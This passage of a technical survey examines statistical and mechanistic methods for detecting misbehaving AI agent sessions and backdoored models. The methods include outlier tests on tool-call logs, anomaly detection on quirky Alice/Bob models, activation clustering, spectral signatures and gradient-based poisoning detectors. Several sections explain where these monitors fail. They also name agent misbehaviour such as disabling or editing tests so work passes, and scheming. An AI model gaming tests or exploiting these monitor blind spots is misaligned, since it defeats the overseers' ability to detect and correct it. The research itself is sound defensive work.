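where $\gamma_j$ is the type of session $j$. Li and colleagues derive this rule from likelihood. For each candidate outlier, they choose the $\mu$ and $\pi$ that make the log most probable, and then they select the candidate with the highest resulting probability.

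### Why the most likely grouping has the most mutual information

Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2017), in *Linear-Complexity Exponentially-Consistent Tests for Universal Outlying Sequence Detection*, showed that the likelihood test is a form of clustering. If all the outliers share one distribution, the test splits the types into two groups to minimise the total Kullback-Leibler divergence from each type to its group's average. Neither paper extends this to mutual information, so the derivation below comes from neither, though each step is standard.

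Let $S$ be the sessions in the candidate outlying group and $R$ the rest, with average types $\bar\gamma_S$ and $\bar\gamma_R$. These averages are the distributions that fit the two groups best. With them, the log-likelihood of the whole log is

$$\ln L(S) = -n|S|\,H(\bar\gamma_S) - n|R|\,H(\bar\gamma_R).$$

Now draw one call at random from the whole log. Let $Z$ be its symbol and $G$ the group of its session. Before anyone knows the group, the uncertainty about the symbol is the pooled entropy $H(\bar\gamma)$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average of all $M$ types. Knowing the group reduces it, so

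$$I(G;Z) = H(\bar\gamma) - \frac{|S|}{M}H(\bar\gamma_S) - \frac{|R|}{M}H(\bar\gamma_R), \qquad \ln L(S) = Mn\,\big[I(G;Z) - H(\bar\gamma)\big].$$

Neither the pooled entropy nor $Mn$ depends on how the analyst divides the sessions, so the grouping with the highest likelihood is also the one with the most mutual information. This still holds for sessions of unequal length if every call counts equally, which gives long sessions more weight.

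Parts of this appear in other fields. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) equates the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, with the mutual information between an observation and its source. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Hard and Soft Assignment Methods for Clustering* (2013) comes closest. It uses mutual information to split the loss of hard clustering into how well each model fits its group and how informative the partition is.

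Assigning labels freely cannot maximise $I(G;Z)$, because all 50 calls in a session share one label and $I(G;Z)$ is high only if the two groups use the tools at different rates.

### Ten sessions

Suppose nine sessions have the type (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) over reading, editing and network use, and one has (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). The average of the ten types is (0.68, 0.272, 0.048), and its entropy is 0.762 nats.

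| Session set aside | Its entropy | Entropy of the other nine, pooled | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outlier | 1.030 | 0.684 | 0.043 |
| A typical session | 0.684 | 0.769 | 0.001 |

Isolating the outlier gives $0.762 - 0.1 \times 1.030 - 0.9 \times 0.684 \approx 0.043$ nats. No other grouping can do better, because even the exact session number gives only 0.043 nats of information about a call's symbol. The log-likelihood multiplies the difference of 0.042 between the two rows by $Mn$. With 50 calls per session, that comes to 21 nats, which makes the correct grouping more than a billion times as likely as the wrong one.

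The example is idealised, since nine real sessions would never have identical frequencies. The theorems are about how often chance variation makes the test give a wrong result.

### How fast the errors fall

If the probability of naming the wrong sessions shrinks roughly like $e^{-\alpha n}$ as the sequences get longer, $\alpha$ is the error exponent. Li and colleagues call a test exponentially consistent if $\alpha$ is above zero. Their benchmark is a test that knows both distributions. Its exponent is $2B(\mu,\pi)$, where

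$$B(\mu,\pi) = -\ln \sum_y \sqrt{\mu(y)\,\pi(y)}$$

is the Bhattacharyya distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. A test that knows only $\pi$ can match this benchmark.

In the ten-session example, $2B$ is 0.198. By a standard bound, the error of the fully informed test is at most $(M-1)e^{-2Bn}$, which is about 0.05% for ten sessions of 50 calls and 5% for a thousand such sessions. The number of calls needed per session to keep the bound at a given level grows only roughly logarithmically with the number of sessions. For a bound of 1%, each session needs about 34 calls if there are ten sessions, 58 if there are a thousand and 93 if there are a million.

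A subtler outlier takes far more calls to identify. If the outlying session differs from the others only by a shift of one percentage point from reading to editing, $2B$ falls to 0.00012, and the same 1% bound for ten sessions requires about 55,000 calls in each.

Without knowledge of either distribution, no test can reach $2B$ for every pair. Li and colleagues show this with three sequences, each following one of two distributions, $p$ or $r$. The outlier is the first sequence if the three follow $p$, $r$ and $r$, and the second if they follow $p$, $r$ and $p$. Only the third sequence differs between these cases, so a test has to distinguish $p$ from $r$ using that sequence's $n$ observations. For $p = (0.3, 0.7)$ and $r = (0.7, 0.3)$, the benchmark $2B$ is 0.174, but the probabilities of the two possible errors cannot both shrink at a rate above 0.087.

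The likelihood test still has a positive exponent for every pair of distributions once there are at least three sequences, and the exponent approaches $2B$ as $M$ grows. A single outlier makes up only $1/M$ of the log, so the average of all the types becomes a good estimate of $\pi$. Li and colleagues bound the shortfall. The exponent is at least the smallest value of $2B(\mu,q)$ over all distributions $q$ with

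$$D(q\,\|\,\pi) \le \frac{2B(\mu,\pi) + \ln(1/\pi_{\min})}{M-1},$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the typical frequency of the rarest symbol. For the ten sessions the right-hand side is 0.457. The outlier itself is only 0.577 from $\pi$, so $q$ can move most of the way to it and the bound promises very little. With a thousand sessions the limit is 0.004. Because of the $\pi_{\min}$ term, a rarely used tool increases the number of sessions needed for a useful guarantee.

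### How many outliers, and whether there are any

These results assume that there is an outlier to find, which an operator can't take for granted. Li and colleagues prove that if all the sessions may be typical, no universal test can make the rates of missed outliers and false alarms both fall exponentially, even when $\pi$ is known. They modify the test so that it reports an outlier only when the best candidate beats the worst by a set margin. The rate of missed outliers then still falls exponentially, while the false alarm rate falls towards zero more slowly.

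The margin used in the proof is very conservative. In log-likelihood per observation it is $2(M-1)k\ln(n+1)/n$ for $k$ symbols, which comes to 4.2 for the ten sessions of 50 calls. The true outlier leads by only 0.42, so the test would report nothing. At the same frequencies, it would need about 870 calls per session to report the outlier. An analyst could lower the margin, but could not use the theorem to determine how low is safe.

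When there are several outliers, the results depend on what the analyst knows about them. In every case, the outliers must make up less than half of the sequences.

| The outliers | What a universal test can achieve |
|---|---|
| A known number, possibly all different | Errors fall exponentially |
| An unknown number, at least one, all from one distribution | Errors fall exponentially |
| As above, but perhaps none | Misses fall exponentially, false alarms more slowly |
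| An unknown number, possibly all different | No test is exponentially consistent, even if it knows $\pi$ |

The last row is the closest to monitoring for unknown faults. Li and colleagues warn against reading it too pessimistically, because it allows each outlier to follow any distribution, and real applications usually restrict the possibilities. For an AI system, though, someone would have to specify the restriction. Assuming that all the misbehaving sessions misbehave in the same way would suffice, but this assumption suits an agent that has found a single trick more than it suits one with several unrelated faults.

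### Tests that can handle a large log

An exhaustive likelihood test tries every possible set of outliers. With 100 sessions and 10 outliers there are about 17 trillion sets. Bu and colleagues replaced the search with a version of K-means that works on types. When the number of outliers $T$ is known, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It picks any session and ranks all the sessions by their divergence from it.
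2. It takes the session in the middle of the ranking as its first estimate of typical behaviour. Since most sessions are typical, the middle one very probably is too, even if the algorithm happened to start from an outlier.
3. It marks the $T$ sessions farthest from that estimate as outliers, averages the rest to get a new estimate, and repeats.

One round of clustering is enough for exponential consistency, and the running time grows only in proportion to $M$. When $M$ is large, however, the error exponent is smaller than the exhaustive test's. In simulations with 20 sequences and 3 outliers, the two tests had similar error rates, and the clustering version was about 50 times faster. When the number of outliers is unknown, Bu and colleagues start with an arbitrary session and the session farthest from it as the two centres.

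In these analyses the number of sequences stays fixed while their length grows. Geiger, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing via Mean- and Median-Based Tests*, let both grow. Their mean-based test averages all the types, including those of the outliers, and flags the $T$ sessions that diverge most from the average. It reaches the full exponent $2B$ if $M$ grows faster than $n$, but not exponentially faster, and the outliers' share of the log tends to zero. If their share stays fixed, they shift the average towards themselves and lower the exponent, which reaches zero when they make up half the log.

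For a fixed share of outliers, Geiger and colleagues take the median frequency of each symbol across sequences and rescale the medians to sum to 1. Their proof covers a version that estimates the medians from the first part of every sequence and looks for outliers in the rest. This version achieves $2B$ with probability approaching one, which is weaker than a guarantee on the overall error rate. In simulations with 500 sequences of 250 observations, the mean-based test did worst except when outliers were scarce. Using the whole sequence for both steps generally worked better than splitting it, but nobody has proved why.

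The median works poorly for rare symbols when sessions are short. If 2% of typical calls use the network, most sessions of fewer than about 35 calls contain no network call. The median frequency of network calls is then zero, so any session that contains one gets an infinite divergence.

### The assumptions against real logs

Bu's group and Geiger's group both tested their methods on simulated sequences generated to satisfy the assumptions. Agent logs satisfy some of those assumptions much better than others.

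The requirement that outliers be in the minority is mild. If a coding agent disables tests in a third of its runs, those runs are too common to count as anomalies in the usual sense, but they still meet the requirement. If it disabled tests in more than half of its runs, the honest runs would be flagged instead. This is because swapping the names of the two groups leaves the mutual information unchanged, so only size shows which group is outlying.

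The number of calls per session is more of a problem. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 sessions from coding agents on GitHub for *AgentLogs*, and the sessions with a log averaged 45.6 tool calls. That average is close to the 50 in the example, but the number of sessions is very large by comparison, as in the setting that Geiger and colleagues study.

With so many short sessions, the choice between ranking and two-way clustering matters. Because of chance variation, an analyst can divide even typical sessions into two halves that look slightly different. For three symbols and $n$ calls per session, a rough normal approximation puts the mutual information of the best such split at $0.32/n$, or 0.006 nats for 50 calls. Isolating one outlier among ten sessions scores 0.043 nats, well above that. Isolating one among a thousand scores only 0.0006 nats, so clustering by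 mutual information would choose the chance split instead. The sessions would need more than 550 calls each to reverse this. A test that assumes one outlier and ranks the sessions by divergence avoids the problem.

Pooling all the sessions of an account gives longer sequences, but it dilutes brief misbehaviour. Suppose an account has 20 sessions of 50 calls each, and one session follows the outlying distribution. The account's network use rises only from 2% to 3.4%. The product $2Bn$, which governs how fast the error shrinks, falls from 9.9 for the single session to 1.9 for the whole account, despite 20 times as many calls.

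The theorems assume that calls are independent, which is false because agents plan their calls. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of almost two million tool calls from real coding work, agents mostly read and search at the start of a request, then edit and build. The call that ends an agent's planning phase makes up 0.1% of all calls but 14.7% of final calls. Agents in *IdeaTrail* (2026), a dataset of scientific research runs, issued an average of 3.27 calls at a time before seeing any results. If the calls in each batch were copies of each other, 50 calls would provide only as much evidence as 15 independent ones, and $e^{-2Bn}$ in the example would rise from 0.00005 to 0.05. Real batches are less repetitive, so the loss should be smaller, but the formula overstates the evidence whenever calls tend to repeat.

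The assumption of one fixed typical distribution also fails. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) found that an agent's mix of actions changed with the type of task, even when the set-up stayed the same. The mix also differs between models. On the coding tasks of *GameLogicBench* (2026), operations that modify files made up 42.9% of Claude Opus 5's tool use and 14.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so a log that covers both models has at least two typical distributions.

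Bu and colleagues prove that their two-centre test tolerates differences among typical distributions, provided that any two of them are closer to each other than any typical distribution is to any outlying one. The outliers must be similarly close to one another. Blatant misbehaviour may meet these conditions. When they are not met, the clusters are likely to reflect the kind of work being done. Suppose that one of 100 sessions is the outlier from the example, about half the rest have the usual type, and the others, which consist mainly of reading code, have the type (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). Separating the two kinds of honest work scores about 0.036 nats, six times as much as isolating the outlier.

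Finally, the alphabet has to be small compared with the length of the sequences. Three symbols are few enough, but they don't distinguish between some important actions. In the billing example, an agent that changes the expected value in a test and an agent that repairs the program both produce an "edit", so their types can be identical, and then no number of calls will separate them. Counting pairs of consecutive calls would preserve some of the order, and *IDE-Bench* (2026) already describes agents by the probability that each tool follows each other tool. However, 3 symbols make 9 possible pairs and 30 make 900, and 50 calls can include only a small fraction of those 900. Li and colleagues left open how fast an alphabet may grow before the guarantees fail. *Exponentially Consistent Low-Complexity Outlier Hypothesis Testing for Continuous Sequences* (2026) extends the approach to continuous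 measurements, which could in principle include embeddings, but it still needs many independent measurements from each source.

### Why a single record gives no such guarantee

Most clustering methods in use embed a whole transcript as one point, so in the terms of the theorems each sequence has length one.

The pooled frequencies of the ten sessions, (0.68, 0.272, 0.048), fit two different logs equally well. In one, 90% of sessions are typical and 10% follow (0.50, 0.20, 0.30). In the other, half the sessions are typical and half follow (0.66, 0.264, 0.076). Someone who sees only one call per session can never distinguish these logs, however many sessions there are. Even two calls per session help, because the chance that both use the network is 0.94% in the first log and 0.31% in the second.

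Vandermeulen and Scott (2015) showed in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples* that, if each group contains $2m-1$ observations from the same component, any mixture of $m$ distributions has a unique explanation with at most $m$ components. This holds without assumptions about the distributions. With $2m-2$ observations per group, some mixtures remain ambiguous. One typical and one outlying distribution therefore require three calls per session, while nine kinds of honest work and one kind of misbehaviour require 19.

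Assumptions about the components can reduce the number of observations needed. *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples* (Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher, 2022) shows that $(2m-1)/(k-1)$ observations suffice for $m$ components if no component in any set of $k$ is a weighted combination of the others in that set. For ten components and $k = 4$, that means 7 calls instead of 19.

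These numbers are small because they are only for estimating the two distributions and how common each is, which an analyst could do with unlimited sessions of three calls each. Deciding which distribution produced a particular session is harder and still takes the dozens of calls that the error exponents imply.

### What contamination hides

The same ambiguity limits every method that treats the records in the log as draws from a single distribution $P = (1-\eta)P^{+} + \eta P^{-}$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of anomalies and $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the distributions of normal and anomalous records. Without an assumption about the anomalies, $P$ does not determine $P^{+}$. For example, $P$ is always consistent with $\eta = 0$, in which case every record is normal.

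Even perfect knowledge of normal behaviour doesn't settle how much of the log is anomalous. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) gives the general construction, which moves some of the normal behaviour into the anomalous component and adjusts the shares to compensate. Suppose that an analyst knows that normal calls follow (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and sees the pooled frequencies of the ten sessions. Each of these accounts fits exactly:

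| Anomalous share | Distribution of the anomalous part |
|---|---|
| 2.9% | (0, 0, 1) |
| 10% | (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) |
| 20% | (0.60, 0.24, 0.16) |
| 100% | (0.68, 0.272, 0.048) |

*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest possible share of anomalous behaviour in the log. The largest share that can be normal is the lowest ratio, across all symbols, of a symbol's frequency in the log to its frequency in normal behaviour. Here that ratio is $0.68/0.70$, or about 97.1%, so the smallest possible anomalous share is about 2.9%.

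To choose among the accounts, statisticians often assume irreducibility, a condition introduced by Blanchard and colleagues (2010), under which the anomalous part contains no portion of the distribution of normal data. This selects the account with the smallest anomalous share. Ruff and colleagues observe that papers on anomaly detection often leave such assumptions about the anomalies implicit, although the methods depend on them. Irreducibility is hard to defend for agents, because a misbehaving agent still spends most of its run reading and editing files like any other. In this example, the assumption would put the anomalous share at 2.9% when the true share is 10%.

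## What is lost when the trusted reference set is dropped?

An operator who runs a model can record its tool calls and answers, and also its activations, the numbers that its internal layers compute while processing an input. Most research on detecting anomalies in activations assumes a trusted reference set, so it shows what the reference contributes and what clustering would have to supply instead.

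### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to detect when a model's output has different internal causes from its outputs on trusted inputs. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022 in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents.

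Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault, watched by cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show. If the model predicts a picture of the diamond, the diamond may really be there, or someone may have tampered with the cameras. The two pictures can be identical, so nobody can tell the cases apart from the output. Christiano proposes a procedure with three steps:

1. Collect cases in which the diamond appears on camera and really is in the vault.
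2. Find an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, for why it predicts such consistent pictures in those cases. For a model that simulates physics, the explanation might be that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms.
3. For each new input, check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the pictures still match, but only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance, so the original explanation no longer applies. Christiano argues that even an atom-for-atom replica would fail the check. Normally the atoms stay in place because they are stable under small disturbances, but here a large disturbance happened to leave their arrangement unchanged.

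Let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, with mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$ over the trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, we ask how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ the normal causes explain. This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because in principle the first customer request in Faroese would raise no alarm if the model handled it by its usual means, and an ordinary request could still raise one.

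Christiano acknowledges a large gap in the proposal, which is that nobody has an adequate definition of "explanation", and finding explanations for real models may be impossible. The proposal also depends heavily on the trusted cases being free of tampering. If a few of them involved tampering, an explanation that covered all of them would cover tampering too.

*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, by Erik Jenner and colleagues, describes a more practical version of the task. The experimenter has a model, a set of trusted inputs on which its behaviour is assumed to be normal, and a set of untrusted inputs to classify. The detector may also learn from the untrusted inputs, but it isn't told which are anomalous. To test a detector, researchers need cases with known answers, and they usually use a backdoor, a hidden trigger in the input that makes the model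 misbehave. Jenner and colleagues warn that backdoors may be poor proxies for real cases, because a backdoored model has been trained to misbehave, while the main worry about a scheming model is that it would misbehave without being trained to.

### Results on the quirky models

The quirky models, which answer truthfully for Alice and by a faulty rule for Bob, are a milder test case. In one addition task, Bob raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 12 + 14 makes 36. If each side had only one name, a detector could do well just by responding to the name, so Johnston and colleagues used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. Their trusted set paired the easiest quarter of the questions with four Alice-like names, and their test set paired the hardest quarter with the 12 other names from each side. On nearly every task, this made detection harder or no easier.

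Johnston and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on each task and compared several kinds of feature. The simplest were raw activations. "Attribution" features estimated how the yes-or-no answer would change if average outputs replaced those of each attention head, a component that moves information between words. "Probe shift" features estimated how much the same replacement would reduce the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer. For Llama, they also tried sparse autoencoders, which represent activations using a few features from a large dictionary.

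They scored these features mainly by Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean and by local outlier factor, which compares how thinly the trusted data lie around a point with how thinly they lie around its neighbours. With only the trusted set to learn from, the best combination averaged an AUC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Mean of detectors, Mistral | Mean of detectors, Llama | Best, Mistral | Best, Llama |
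|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
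| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Some of the failures occurred because there was little to detect. On the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama had not learned to treat Bob's hard questions differently from Alice's. The science task was also accidentally flawed, because the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. But Llama did learn Bob's behaviour on the populations and sentiment tasks, and most detectors still performed near chance. The "best" columns also overstate performance, because picking the best detector and layer requires labels.

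Trying more detectors had limited benefit. Scores based on activations tended to succeed and fail together, and the correlation between Mahalanobis distance and local outlier factor was 0.97. Attribution features were more independent, but simply combining them with activations did not improve detection.

One result does support Christiano's idea. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance separated Alice from Bob slightly better on questions where both give the same answer (0.83) than on those where they disagree (0.79), so the detector was responding to something other than a wrong answer, possibly Bob's rule or some trace of his name. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where little is at stake, but that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

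### What an unlabelled batch adds

These detectors scored each test record separately. EleutherAI, the research group behind the quirky models, also tried "offline" detectors that process the whole test set at once, without labels for which records are Bob's. In its *MAD research update*, the best offline detector averaged an AUC of 0.94 on Mistral, against 0.87 for the best detector that scored records one at a time.

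The mixture formula for a log shows why a batch can help. If $p$ is the density of the batch, $p^+$ that of normal records, $p^-$ that of anomalies and $\eta$ the share of anomalies, then

$$\frac{p(x)}{p^+(x)} = (1-\eta) + \eta\,\frac{p^-(x)}{p^+(x)}.$$

The analyst can estimate the ratio $p/p^+$ without labels, because the trusted set gives an estimate of $p^+$ and the batch gives an estimate of $p$. Ranking records by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by $p^-/p^+$, which is the best possible order even for someone who knows both distributions, and it doesn't require knowing $\eta$. An analyst who has only the trusted set can only flag records that are improbable under $p^+$. If the trusted set is dropped, the analyst has no estimate of $p^+$ and can't compute the ratio.

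Both densities are hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions, so the most successful offline score, quantum entropy, uses a coarser comparison. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data have a variance of 1 in every direction. If the batch then has a much larger variance in some direction, something in the batch is new. The score has the form $\sum_j w_j z_j^2$, where $z_j$ is a record's coordinate along the $j$th principal component of the rescaled batch, measured from the trusted mean. Quantum entropy lies between the squared Mahalanobis distance, which weights all components equally, and a score that uses only the first component, the direction of greatest excess variance.

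How rare can the anomalies be? Suppose they all shift the rescaled activations by $\delta$ standard deviations in one direction. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to $1 + \eta(1-\eta)\delta^2$. By a standard result on large random matrices, the leading component of $n$ records in $d$ dimensions begins to reflect this shift only when

$$\eta(1-\eta)\,\delta^2 > \sqrt{d/n}.$$

With a million records of 4,096 numbers each, the right-hand side is 0.064. A shift of about 0.5 standard deviations is then enough if half the records are anomalous, but the shift has to exceed 8 standard deviations if only 0.1% are.

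EleutherAI gives a similar reason for caution. Bob uses a single strategy per task, so the batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If the anomalies were all different, collecting them would help much less.

The ratio argument also assumes that normal records in the batch follow the same distribution as the trusted ones. The quirky experiments break this assumption because their test questions are harder than the trusted ones, so an offline detector can mistake difficulty for misbehaviour. On Llama, quantum entropy averaged only 0.79.

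EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* examined that drop. (It describes the offline data slightly differently, as easy Alice and easy Bob questions, but the detector still knew which examples were trusted.) The best predictor of success was the separation between the two groups' mean activations, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, relative to the total variance:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma}.$$

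Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the two groups combined. Johnston and colleagues report that no detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. When the groups are the same size, the difference between them accounts for $S/4$ of the variance, so a detector with a trusted set usually succeeded once Bob's behaviour explained about 2.5% of the variance. EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and gave the work lower priority.

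A clustering algorithm without a reference would have to pick out that 2.5% from everything else that varies. EleutherAI's plots of activations suggest that this sometimes works. In a middle layer of Mistral, on the city populations task, the direction of greatest variance separated Alice from Bob, and the next separated easy questions from hard ones. An analyst with no trusted set could have found Bob there. On the sentiment task, the same layer separated true answers from false ones but did not visibly separate Alice from Bob. The first layer showed clear clusters for both tasks, but they matched none of the categories the researchers had defined.

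### Attribution to trusted examples

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a method that leaves activations aside and relies even more on the trusted set. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights. After each change, it records the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, where the loss measures how improbable the altered model makes a given output. For the new input, that output is the one the unaltered model actually gave. If two inputs depend on the same internal machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The basic score is the average correlation with the trusted examples $z_1, \dots, z_m$,

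$$s(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\operatorname{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i; w),\, \ell(x, \hat y; w)\big),$$

where $w$ stands for the altered weights and $\hat y$ for the model's original output. A low score means that the trusted examples don't account for the output.

A backdoor has to leave ordinary performance intact, or testing would expose it. It should therefore sit mainly in directions of the weight space that hardly affect trusted outputs, and the loss on inputs that trigger it should respond to different weight changes than the loss on trusted inputs. A test on a small image network with about 12,500 weights measured gradients, which show how the loss on an input responds to each weight. For clean images, 208 directions captured 90% of the gradient's energy, while for images with the trigger, it took 1,605. The theoretical condition for detection was only narrowly met, since the quantity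 that must exceed 1 was 1.15.

On BackdoorBench, a standard collection of backdoored image models, the trusted set held between 2,500 and 3,157 images, and the method used another set of the same size to guide the changes to the weights. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, the best version that scored inputs one at a time had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best competitor. The rating runs from 0 to 1. It rises as the attack succeeds less often and falls as the model loses accuracy, and a defence that does nothing gets 0.5. When only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, the ratings fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also set each detector's threshold at the value that gave it the highest rating, which an operator without labels couldn't do.

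The language model experiments used 313 trusted examples, plus 4,096 clean ones to guide the sampling. The competing detectors had the same data but worked on activations.

| Model and trigger | Best activation detector (AUC) | Functional attribution (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed tag in the prompt | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, a biography that implies a certain job | 0.761 | 0.982 |

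The trigger in the last row requires the model to infer the user's job from context, and most of the activation detectors did little better than chance on it. Misbehaviour may not be separate from normal behaviour in activation space.

The method is slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation detectors. At that rate, a million short exchanges would take one high-end processor about 139 days. The researchers suggest using it to check what a faster detector has flagged.

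Comparing the test images in a batch with each other also helped here. Adding the correlations between them to their correlations with the trusted images raised the average rating on BackdoorBench from 0.93 to 0.97. The same correlations suggest what a version without a reference set might find. In a language model with two separate backdoors, normal responses and the responses to each backdoor formed distinct clusters when the correlations were plotted. In an image model, however, the inputs clustered mainly by predicted class, and the anomalies formed smaller clusters inside or beside those. In a quirky arithmetic model, the main division was between answers of "true" and "false", with Alice and Bob separated within each, so splitting the data into two clusters would probably have separated the two answers rather than Alice from Bob.

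### Clustering activations without a reference

Two methods from 2018 tried to find anomalies in activations without any clean examples. They were meant for cases where an attacker has slipped poisoned examples into a classifier's training data, which is a narrower problem than monitoring. A typical poisoned example is a picture of a dog with a small added pattern, labelled "cat". After training on many of these, the network classifies anything with the pattern as a cat.

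In activation clustering, a method by Chen and colleagues, the defender first trains the network on the suspect data. The defender then takes all the examples labelled "cat", records their activations in a late layer, compresses the activations to a few dimensions, and uses k-means to divide them into two clusters. The network classifies both real cats and patterned dogs as "cat", but it relies on different features for each, so they should fall into different clusters. The defender treats the smaller cluster as suspect and repeats the procedure for every label.

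Spectral signatures, by Tran, Li and Madry, also works through one label at a time. The defender subtracts the mean activation $\bar a$ from each example's activation $a_i$ and finds the direction $v$ in which the results vary most. Each example then gets the score

$$s_i = \langle a_i - \bar a,\; v\rangle^2,$$

and the defender removes the examples with the highest scores. If the poisoned examples all differ from the rest in the same way, they stretch the data in that direction, and $v$ lines up with it.

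Suppose 250 of the 5,000 examples labelled "cat" are poisoned and differ from the real cats by 10 units in one direction, while real cats have a variance of 1 in every direction. The poisoned examples raise the variance in their direction to $1 + 0.05 \times 0.95 \times 10^2 = 5.75$, which makes it the leading direction, the one with the most variance. On average, poisoned examples score about 91 and real cats score about 1. But if real cats also differ in brightness, with a variance of 9, brightness becomes the leading direction and the poisoned examples no longer stand out. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) notes that the method works only when the spectral feature of the poisoned examples is large enough.

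K-means has the same weakness. Splitting off the poisoned examples reduces the average squared distance to the centres by 4.75, but splitting the cats into bright and dark halves reduces it by about 5.7 if brightness follows a bell curve, so the algorithm splits by brightness. Rarer groups are harder to isolate. Even without the variation in brightness, a group that makes up 0.1% of the examples would have to lie more than 25 standard deviations away for K-means with two clusters to isolate it.

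K-means returns two clusters even when no data is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026), which combines the two methods for medical images, adds a threshold because without one it reports a spurious minority cluster in every clean class. Some false positives remain on clean data even with the threshold, so the evaluation includes datasets with no poisoning. The combined detector flags an example only if it is in a suspect cluster and its spectral score is in the top tenth of its class. This reduces false alarms, but the detector misses any poisoned example that either method alone would miss.

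Neither method needs a trusted set, but both use the labels in the training data. Examples labelled "cat" should resemble each other, so grouping by label removes most of the harmless variation before clustering starts. Deployment logs have no such labels. Grouping transcripts by task would be a rough substitute, but an honest code repair and a dishonest one can be more alike than two honest repairs in different programming languages.

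### Newer tests on language models

Poisoned training data for a language model consist of prompts and answers, with no short list of classes to sort them by. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared ways of finding such examples before fine-tuning Llama 2 7B. They used four question sets and four kinds of trigger, from rare strings of letters to a biblical writing style. The poisoned answers, usually a tenth of the data, told the user to click a malicious link.

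One of the methods, CUBE, clusters hidden states, much as activation clustering does. It found between 98% and 100% of the poisoned examples, but its F1 score ranged from 31% to 71%, so between 45% and 81% of the examples it flagged were clean. In the worst case, it discarded about half the dataset to remove the poisoned tenth.

GraCeFul, another method in the comparison, also clusters the examples, but by their gradients. It found between 89% and 100% of the poisoned examples, with F1 scores of 94% or higher. The choice of what to cluster clearly mattered a lot. A gradient depends on the answer as well as the prompt, and the poisoned answers all contained the same kind of instruction, so the poisoned examples probably had similar gradients. GraCeFul's result may not carry over to misbehaviour with more varied outputs.

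Both clustering methods performed poorly when a very small or very large share of the data was poisoned. When more than half was poisoned, their average F1 scores fell to 50% or less, as expected of methods that treat the minority as suspect.

Zhao and colleagues propose to avoid this by scoring each example separately. They arrange its gradient as a matrix and compute the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_j$, which measure how strongly the gradient points in each of its main directions. With $p_j = \sigma_j / \sum_l \sigma_l$, the score is the normalised entropy

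$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\ln 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} p_j \ln p_j.$$

The score is near 0 when one direction dominates and equals 1 when all 16 are equally strong. The proposed explanation is that a poisoned example has to train the model to respond to the trigger while preserving its normal behaviour, which spreads the gradient over more directions. The program sets the threshold in the valley between the two peaks in the distribution of scores. If it finds no clear valley, it uses 0.7, a value chosen from experiments.

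This method found every poisoned example at all shares tested, from 1% to 90%, but its false alarms varied more. When 5% or less of the data was poisoned, its F1 score averaged 82%. On one of the four question sets, more than 40% of the examples it flagged were clean, even at the usual 10% poisoned. The comparison comes from the method's own developers, but it shows that a detector can work without either a trusted set or clusters if its assumption about anomalies is specific enough. This method assumes that anomalies have high spectral entropy. That may be true of backdoors in training data, but nobody has shown it for an agent that edits an inconvenient test.

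### Using the log as its own reference

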